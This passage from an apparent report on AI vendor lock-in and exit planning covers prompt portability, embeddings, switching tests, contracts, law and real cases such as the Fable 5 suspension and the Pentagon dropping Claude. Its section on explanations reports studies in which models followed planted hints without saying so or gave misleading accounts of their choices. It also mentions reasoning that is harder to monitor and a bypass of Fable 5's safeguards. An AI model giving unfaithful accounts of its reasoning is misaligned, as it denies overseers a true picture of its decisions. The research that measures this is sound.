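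Output formats are a common cause of outright failure. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which used 128,000 labelled examples, found that instructions about meaning carry over reliably but rules about output structure need rework. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two candidate models because they couldn't reliably produce the structured text its product required. A third had the same trouble until engineers added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked well, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on it.

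The insurer should therefore write out all its rules, even those the current model seems to infer, and keep them separate from the formatting instructions. If it then changed providers, it would mostly need to rewrite the formatting instructions.

### Tools and test sets

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with software tools, also needs a harness, the surrounding program that provides the tools, returns their results and manages the instructions. Harnesses seem to transfer fairly well between models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of six other models by 9.8 points on average. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised three other models' scores on coding tasks by 0.3 to 17.3 points.

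Both compare the borrowed harness only with each model's basic one, so the new model might have done even better with a harness of its own. *ExpHarness* (2026) tested this and found that a harness moved from a large model to a small one did worse than one trained for the small model. Some models may also be less adaptable than others. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek warns that a model overfitted to one harness may do much worse in another, and reports that its model handled different harnesses well in the company's own tests.

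The insurer can keep this layer portable by defining the agent's tools, and the checks on their use, in its own code. A provider can shut down tools it hosts even if it keeps its models available. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would shut down its Agent Builder, stored prompts and evaluation tools on 30 November 2026. Customers who kept their prompts and tests only there had to move them, even if they planned to stay with OpenAI.

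A test set is easy to move if it is a plain file of real inputs, each with the decision that experienced staff consider correct. If the insurer used the old model's answers as the standard, a new model would lose marks for correcting the old one's mistakes. Tursio drew 110 questions from its customers' work, in three levels of difficulty, and favoured questions that its software had previously failed. Few developers seem to do this, since only 4.5 per cent of the changes in Kim's data mentioned a test suite.

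### Why stored embeddings have to be recomputed

Suppose the insurer lets staff search old claims by meaning. An embedding model converts each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents about similar things get similar lists. When someone types a question, the same model converts it into a list, and the software looks for the documents with the most similar lists.

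Each embedding model has its own coordinate system. In a simplified example where embeddings have only two numbers, model A places burst pipes at (0.9, 0.1) and thefts at (0.1, 0.9), while model B does the reverse. If the insurer switches to model B but keeps the old embeddings, a question about burst pipes becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the search returns thefts. The software reports no error, because the old embeddings are the same length as the new ones and one of them is always closest to the question. The same problem occurs with real embeddings, which can have more than a thousand numbers.

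The insurer therefore has to run every document through the new model. Researchers have translated embeddings from one model's coordinates to another's, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but the insurer would still need to check that searches worked afterwards. Keeping the old embeddings doesn't help once the model that made them is gone, because the insurer can no longer convert new questions into embeddings that can be compared with them.

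Many developers had to think about this on 22 April 2026, when OpenAI emailed its customers a list of models it planned to shut down, including the embedding model text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI sent a correction the same day, and the model was not on its list of planned shutdowns in November. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer pointed out that switching would mean re-embedding the entire history.

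Other providers have carried out such retirements. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) announced that requests to three of its embedding models would fail from 4 April 2026. Google retired two of its own embedding models, and the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* shows that some developers learned of it from error messages.

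The computing is cheap. Suppose the insurer has 3 million documents of 500 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure text). At two cents per million tokens, the price of text-embedding-3-small, converting all 1.5 billion tokens costs $30. Most of the expense comes from rebuilding the search index and checking that staff can still find what they need. The insurer should keep the original documents, because without them it would have nothing to convert. It should also keep the conversion program and a set of questions for which it knows the right documents. It can then build the new index beside the old one and switch once the new one finds the right documents for those questions.

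### Fine-tuned models and agent memory

Fine-tuning trains a model further on the deployer's own examples. If the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, the deployer usually can't move it elsewhere. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to create new ones through its self-service platform. Its April announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, covered fine-tuned versions of six models. One customer complained about the time many people had spent adjusting theirs.

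The portable part is the training examples, which the insurer could use to fine-tune another model. If it had fine-tuned an open-weight model, it could also keep the trained parameters. Soft prompts, which consist of learned numbers rather than words, are also tied to one model. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, notes that without costly retraining they become obsolete when the underlying model changes.

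Agent memory can be harder to move well, because a transcript contains habits as well as facts. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of replacing the model partway through linked shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. A strong model that inherited a weaker one's history generally did worse than when it handled every task itself, even among runs with the same earlier successes and failures. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two models mentioned the budget and checking its work less often after inheriting the smaller one's history.

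When a small model handed over to a larger one, replacing the full history with a summary raised the share of remaining tasks the larger model completed from 23.7 to 29.9 per cent, still less than it completed with a history of its own. When the larger model handed over to the smaller, a summary lowered the share completed from 28.6 to 14.7 per cent. The insurer could store dates, amounts and promises to customers in its own claims file, so that it can discard a transcript without losing them. It would have to test whether a new model works better with or without the old transcript.

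How well an agent follows rules may change less. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested three models under pressure to break their rules. The models followed the rules between 93.8 and 97.1 per cent of the time, so switching between any two of them changed compliance by at most 3.3 points.

### Approvals and contracts

A security approval normally covers one model on one host, so the insurer can't reuse it after switching to another. It can only get the second approval in advance. Verint considered only models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, which ruled out many candidates. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate finalist but was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. Verint chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's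 Nova 2 Lite for processing files.

Contracts are hard to change because the provider has to agree. The notice period matters most. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can also move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to Kim. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, so an insurer that needs 60 working days to move would be 17 working days short, and its queue would reach 20,400 claims.

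Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic retired models with 60 to 76 days' notice, 79 to 97 per cent of the changes in Kim's data came late, compared with 14 per cent when OpenAI retired a service with a year's notice. But 97 per cent also came late for an OpenAI model with six months' notice. Many developers therefore don't use the time they get.

The insurer should ask for notice at least as long as its exit time and for the return of its data in a usable format. It also needs to avoid a minimum spend so high that it can't afford to pay two providers during a move. Notice helps little, however, if the provider collapses. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* describes a chatbot that Los Angeles schools introduced in March 2024. By July, the company that built it had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was offline.

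### The switching test

All of this preparation is guesswork until the insurer tries to move. A switching test has five steps:

1. Collect real claims, with the decisions that experienced readers agree on, and include rare kinds on purpose. Keep the set private, so that no model can have learned the answers in training.
2. Fix the pass marks for accuracy, format, speed and cost before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people who want the move to succeed will be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieves.
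3. Order a team to leave the current provider, and start a clock.
4. Connect the second model, run the test set, and then give the model a full day's claims while the current one still makes the real decisions.
5. Stop the clock when the second model meets every mark, and record what took the time.

The test set must be large enough that a bad model is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose the insurer will accept misread sums in at most 2 per cent of claims. With 100 test claims and two errors allowed, a model that misreads 4 per cent would still pass 23 per cent of the time. With 1,000 claims and 20 errors allowed, it would pass less than once in a thousand trials. Rare kinds of claim need their own pass marks, because if 15 of the 1,000 claims should go to an investigator, a model that misses them all can still score 98.5 per cent overall.

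A program can check a sum of money against the right answer, but free text needs a judge. Verint used another language model to mark answers, and first compared its marks with those of human assessors. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic marker accepted 90.5 per cent of the right answers but also 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is *c*, such a marker reports

0.905*c* + 0.375(1 − *c*) = 0.375 + 0.53*c*.

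A real gap of 10 points between two models therefore appears as a gap of 5.3, so the insurer would underestimate how much worse a replacement was if it trusted the reported scores. Casey and colleagues corrected for this, and accounted for the small number of answers they had marked by hand, by calculating a range of plausible differences from the old model. For Qwen3-32B, the range was 4 to 16 points better than the old model on Verint's questions.

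The time a trial takes can be as informative as the scores. Suppose the insurer's team needs 9 working days instead of the planned 5, because it spends 4 of them waiting for the security department to approve the new provider. By then 10,800 claims would be waiting, more than the limit of 10,000. Getting the approval in advance would cut the time back to 5 days. The insurer should repeat the trial when either model changes, since a pass applies only to the versions tested.

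### Three places to switch to

The insurer can sign up a second provider, use the same model through another cloud company, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. These options protect against different ways of losing access to its AI system.

| Option | Losses it covers | Losses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider's model | Retirement, a closed account, the first provider's collapse, many outages | Orders or outages that affect both providers, errors that both models make |
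| The same model through another cloud | Outages at the first host, a closed account there | Retirement or withdrawal of the model, all of its errors |
| An open-weight model run in-house | Retirement, withdrawal of access, a provider's collapse | Faults in the insurer's own machines, a shortage of staff who can run them |

The second option takes the least preparation, because the prompts and most of the test results should still apply. It helps during an outage, but not if the model itself becomes unavailable. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 disappeared from Amazon's cloud as well as from Anthropic's own service.

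An open-weight model gives the most control, provided that the insurer downloads a copy, obtains the machines to run it and tests the whole arrangement before an emergency. As a fallback, it should be compared with the model the insurer uses now, which may be a year or two old, rather than with the best closed models. Verint's open-weight choice was cheaper and more accurate than the closed model it replaced. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones matters more when a task needs the newest models. In that case, the insurer might accept a weaker model for simple claims and send difficult ones to its readers.

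### Why two providers are not two independent safeguards

Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But they may share a cloud company, a network or a surge in demand. If each fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the probability that both fail together is

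*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.3, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31 per cent. That is 27 hours a year, about 31 times as long as if the outages were independent. A second provider is still worth having, since the insurer would otherwise be without a model for 88 hours a year, but it removes about 70 per cent of the downtime rather than 99 per cent. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at overlapping times. That could have been a coincidence, but it would still have left a customer who relied on those three without a working model that afternoon.

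Models from different providers also often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

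*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one.

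*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap could have been due to chance.

All three studies used multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong, so models that read invoices may make the same mistake less often. Still, agreement between two models doesn't prove that they are right. Suppose each model misreads 80 claims a day, and on 30 of those claims both give the same wrong sum. Comparing their answers would expose each model's other 50 errors but miss these 30, and switching models wouldn't correct them. The insurer therefore also needs checks that don't depend on a language model, such as comparing the sum with the policy limit or having a person read a sample.

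Every request passes through the gateway, so if it fails, the insurer loses access to both providers. The gateway may also fail to switch providers when it should. For example, a fault at a provider can produce the error message that normally means a customer has sent too many requests. A gateway that responds to this message by waiting will stay with the broken service.

Gateways also attract attackers, because they hold the access keys to every provider. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, and the second attack stole the keys stored in some installations. The insurer should install only versions it has reviewed, limit what each key can do and spend, and be able to replace all its keys quickly. It also needs a tested way to reach at least one provider without the gateway.

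### What the law provides

DORA requires firms to document, test and periodically review their exit plans for critical or important functions. The plans must identify alternatives and allow the firm to move the service and its data to another provider, or back in-house, without disrupting business. The contract must also provide for a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running.

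In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. It distinguishes a planned exit from a stressed one, such as when a provider becomes insolvent. The insurer's original timetable of 60 working days might be enough for a planned exit but would fail in a stressed one.

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" a right to switch providers. The term covers cloud infrastructure and much online software, so it probably includes AI models that customers use on demand through a shared cloud, although the definition doesn't mention them. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the switch costs it, and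 after that it may charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules for customised services and smaller providers, so a customer should check which version applies to its contract.

The Act lets customers take their own data with them, including what they put into the service and what it produced for them, but not the provider's trade secrets. An insurer could therefore recover its documents and past results but not the model's parameters. Whether it could take a fine-tuned model is less clear, because such a model combines the customer's examples with the provider's parameters. The Act covers customers who choose to leave, but it doesn't oblige a provider to keep offering a model. It applies to services for customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so a British insurer could rely on it only for its business in the EU.

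## How long real exits have taken

The insurer expects to need 60 working days to leave its model, or 5 if it prepares, but it has never had to do so for real. A few organisations have, and enough detail is public to compare their exits with the insurer's plan. The useful details in each case are who ended access, how much notice users had, what replaced the system, how long the exit took and what the planners got wrong.

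### Fable 5 disappears for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received a US government export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order in a letter that required a licence for any export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened penalties for non-compliance.

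The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company, who said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had never mentioned a security threat before. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. On either account, the order took effect immediately and customers had no notice, although Anthropic promises 60 days before it retires a model.

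*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Claude Marketplaces, a small site for users of Anthropic's products, reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors. Someone using a chat window could therefore continue with a weaker model. A company whose software called Fable 5 directly needed a person to notice the errors and change the setting on a Friday night.

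Some companies may have used Fable 5 without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some business software automatically adopts a provider's latest model. It advised clients to check their routing rules and fallback settings for hidden references to Fable 5. It also warned them not to redirect work to another model without checking their promises to customers, data restrictions and industry rules. For a regulated firm, those checks could take much longer than changing the setting.

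There is little evidence of what customers lost. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, as Nolan reports, but he is not quoted naming a service that stopped. <br>

An engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches says the two sides cut off and restored access for paying customers, including him, without consulting them, but he doesn't report any damage to his business. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have dismissed staff or retired older software because of it. The case is good evidence of how fast customers can lose access, but we can learn little from it about the effects of losing access after years of reliance.

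An administration official had told Axios that the lockdown could end within a few weeks, and it did. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group comprised over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

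Customers who had bought Fable 5 through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds had to wait longer for its return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. A deployer that had waited for Fable 5 to return would therefore have been wise to rerun its tests.

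Suppose the insurer had moved its claims reader from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on the day of release and kept no way to return. With 12 working days between the order and the model's return, its queue would have passed the limit of 10,000 on 25 June and reached 14,400 by the morning of 1 July. If it had kept its Opus 4.8 prompts, settings and approvals, it could have switched back on Monday morning with no queue. After an upgrade, the previous model is often the easiest fallback, if it is still on sale and the deployer has kept the setup.

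### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Department of Defense ended its access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks, where one of its main uses was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

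On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, allowed six months for a handover to another provider (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland, *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*). The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes it from defence work. Sources disagree about the date of the designation. A Reuters report in Military Times gives 3 March, and Janes, a defence publisher, describes a letter Anthropic received on 4 March. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement from 5 March that called the designation "effective immediately".

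CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made public an internal memo dated 6 March that gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on defence work. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. In Shelby's terms, units could apply to keep only their irreducible dependences.

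Forecasts of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Anthropic's models varied widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected replacements to be ready "very soon" (heise online, *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*). He also said that operations in Iran would need more than a month just to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

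The work is slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to detach each integration separately, any replacement must pass security reviews before it is used in a classified system, and operators have to learn how the new model tends to fail. The military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, for intelligence analysis and targeting. Its builders had made some of its prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software.

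Some users acted quickly. By 20 March the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it. They still had to finish replacing it, which is much harder than starting.

One official told Reuters that staff now used Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the searches through large datasets that Claude used to do. Other staff delayed on purpose because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet for the agency, which would otherwise have risked paying to move away and then paying again to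 return. But if many managers make the same bet, the organisation can reach its deadline with little of the work done.

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he was referring to classified systems, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He didn't say whether the 90 per cent counted systems, users or tasks. The remaining tenth could have been trivial or contained the hardest cases.

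The law was unsettled until late in the process, so for almost seven months a manager who hoped to keep Claude had some reason to wait for the courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in its challenge to the wider government restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority gave weight to Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

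About eight months after Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk, a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*). This is the Pentagon's own account of an order it wanted carried out. It doesn't mention exemptions or say whether every contractor has stopped using the products.

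If the account is right, the exit took about a third longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed, but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. His estimate may have been too cautious, or it may describe an ordinary replacement that doesn't have the defence secretary's attention. OpenAI also had an early start, because it had announced its own deal with the Pentagon by early March. The department may also have saved time by shortening its checks, which would make the speed less reassuring.

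OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over in Maven. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the government platform didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

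Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. He was concerned that a model could fall behind its rivals, but a second approved model would also have shortened this exit. Unlike Fable 5's customers, the Pentagon could keep using Claude while engineers prepared its replacements. The military reportedly still used it in the war with Iran after the designation. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 6 March, some units would have had no model for much of the eight months of replacement work.

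### Homes for Ukraine moves in-house

Homes for Ukraine, a British scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, ran on a data platform rather than an AI model, but it is relevant because the government adopted the software in a crisis and later replaced it completely. The account below comes from Tech Trenches, which argues against relying on suppliers that are hard to leave.

Palantir offered to run the system for free in March 2022, and it was live in nine days. When the free period ended six months later, the government awarded Palantir a £4.5 million contract without a tender. The government's chief commercial officer complained to Palantir about companies that offer public bodies free or nearly free services "to gain a commercial foothold". The responsible department still renewed the contract for £5.5 million because, according to the newsletter, leaving looked riskier than staying. By September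 2025 the department was running its own replacement, which was saving millions of pounds a year.

The government used the system for three and a half years, but the date it decided to leave isn't in the newsletter, so the length of the exit is unknown and can't be compared with the nine days it took to join. The department might have been content with Palantir for three years and then spent six months building the replacement, or it might have tried to leave from the start.

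The move proves only that any lock-in wasn't permanent, although Palantir says it proves there was none. If a department renews a contract because it fears switching, it is locked in at that moment, even if it later finds the money and staff to leave. The planners seem to have missed that a free trial also needs an exit plan. The department could have asked for one in the first week, before its work came to depend on the platform.

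England's National Health Service may face the same difficulty on a larger scale. It used Palantir's software for £1 during the pandemic and later signed a seven-year contract worth £330 million for a national data platform. A break clause lets it leave in early 2027, but by September 2026 the health minister had warned that normal procurement was unlikely to produce a replacement by March. If the health service leaves, it may have to choose between a gap in service and an arrangement with Palantir to cover the transition, so it needed to start looking for a replacement well before the break date.

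### OpenAI gives Cursor eleven weeks

Cursor is a coding tool that uses AI models from several providers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI used a change-of-ownership clause in its contract with Cursor. In late August 2026, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, about eleven weeks later. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* quotes OpenAI as saying this was the longest notice the contract allowed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, OpenAI said it was ending access because it didn't trust companies run by Elon Musk to keep to its terms.

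Cursor was to keep access to OpenAI's existing models until the cut-off, but OpenAI withheld future ones from the start. The notice period therefore protected Cursor's existing service but not its ability to keep up with rivals.

The loss itself posed little risk to Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and Cursor also has its own models. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models by entering their own OpenAI access key, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists several functions the key won't restore, including autocomplete and background agents. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models mainly through those functions would lose a lot, even though the models handle little of Cursor's total traffic.

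Cursor appears to have got the important decision right by offering models from several providers. It couldn't prevent a supplier from withdrawing, because the withdrawal followed from a change of ownership. Any deployer that might be bought should check its contracts for clauses that let a supplier withdraw after a sale.

### Comparing the exits

| Case | Who ended access | Notice to users | Exit time | Substitute |
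|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US government | None | Immediate where sessions fell back automatically; access returned after 19 days | Opus 4.8 and other models |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The Pentagon itself | 180 days | About 8 months, by its own account | ChatGPT and Grok, with some manual work |
| Homes for Ukraine | The responsible department | It chose its own date | Unknown; replacement running 3½ years after launch | In-house system |
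| OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI | About 11 weeks | Unknown; cut-off set for 12 November 2026 | Claude, Cursor's own models, users' own OpenAI keys |

A long exit can do less harm than a short one, because the harm depends on how long a service goes without a working system. That gap is the exit time minus the time the old system keeps running. The Pentagon took eight months but kept Claude for much of that period. A company with software tied to Fable 5 might have needed only three days to switch, but it would have spent all three without its model.

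Four cases are too few to give a typical exit time, and they aren't a fair sample. Two involve the same provider and the same government within four months, and none began with silent degradation. All four attracted attention because the parties were famous or in dispute. Firms that quietly change models over a weekend don't make the news, and neither do firms that want to leave but can't, so the cases may miss both the easiest exits and the hardest.

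The cases show that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in less than a year when its leaders insist, but few deployers have the Pentagon's money or its power over suppliers.

The insurer can use the Pentagon's overrun to test its own timetable. If its prepared switch also overran by a third, it would take nearly 7 working days instead of 5, and the queue would reach 8,000 claims, still under the limit of 10,000. An unprepared switch would take 80 days instead of 60 and leave 96,000 claims waiting.

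## Keeping AI decisions understandable

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven software. A team can rebuild a process only if somebody knows what it does. This is also a problem for the insurer, whose water-damage rule is unwritten.

A deployer may need to understand why an AI system made a particular decision, how the system behaves across cases, or how the whole process works. It can understand any one of these without the others. For example, a manager may be able to explain why the model refused a claim last month without knowing how it will treat next month's claims. Someone who has read many of the model's decisions may be able to predict nearly all of them but have no idea how to repair the software that feeds it claims.

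| What the deployer needs to understand | Test | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why one decision came out as it did | Reconstruct a past decision | Exact model version and settings, inputs, instructions in force that day, tool calls and their results, output, human edits |
| How the system behaves across cases | Predict its outputs on unseen cases | Written specification, past cases with their outcomes, dated list of changes to the model and instructions |
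| How the whole process works | Repair or replace a component without the AI that made it | Specification with the reason for each rule, code and tests, list of connected systems, past faults and repairs |

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose a customer complains in September about a claim that the insurer refused in March. Staff retrieve the record and run the claim again with the same model version, instructions and documents. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. If the model refuses the claim in 29 of 30 reruns, the refusal followed from the model's inputs, but if it refuses in only 16, the claim had close to an even chance of being approved.

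Small gaps in the records can ruin this test. A log that lists the model as "latest" doesn't identify it, and a link to the instructions is useless if somebody has edited them since the decision. The records also need to include human edits. If a clerk corrected the amount before approving the decision, a record of only the final amount would make the correction look like the model's work.

A rerun shows that the refusal was no accident, but not which facts caused it. Staff can find out by changing one fact at a time and running the claim again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 responses,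 which showed that the old names had misled the model.

The insurer could recover its water-damage rule in the same way. Suppose the model refers a claim to an investigator in 28 of 30 runs. Changing the claim amount makes no difference, but moving the start of the policy from last month to three years ago cuts the referrals to 2 in 30. Staff can then write down a candidate rule about new policies and check it on other claims. They should treat the rule as provisional, because Karvonen and colleagues warn that many explanations built from such experiments are partly wrong or miss an important cause, even when each measured effect is sound.

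All this depends on access to the old model. After the provider retires it, staff still have records of its inputs and outputs, but they can no longer change a fact in a claim and see whether the decision changes. A replacement model might refuse the same claim for a different reason. An unannounced update under the same name is worse, because staff could rerun a claim from March on the September version and mistake the result for an explanation of the original decision.

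The insurer should therefore investigate open complaints and unwritten rules before the retirement date. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation of 5 to 15 experiments, so investigating 300 complaints might cost $300 to $600, or more if the files are long or the model is expensive. An insurer that uses an open-weight model can instead keep the parameters and the software that runs them.

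### The model's own account

Asking the model for its reasons is much easier than running experiments. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions: the written reasoning determines the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning would change the answer.

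Models often fail to meet them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments, including some from 2025, in which researchers planted a hint in a question and the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Other work in the review found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that some models keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The insurer might therefore trust the reasoning more when a claim requires several steps through a policy than when the model only has to classify a photograph.

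Explanations can be unfaithful in places and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

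(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it gains 9 of the 30 available points, a score of 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

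But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although its first explanation had implied that it would stay on course in either case.

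These results come from short questions with two possible answers, so the rates for insurance claims could be different. Staff should treat a model's stated reason as a suggestion about what to test. If the stated reason for refusing a claim is that the invoice had no date, they can add a date and run the claim again.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models advance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

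### Looking inside the model

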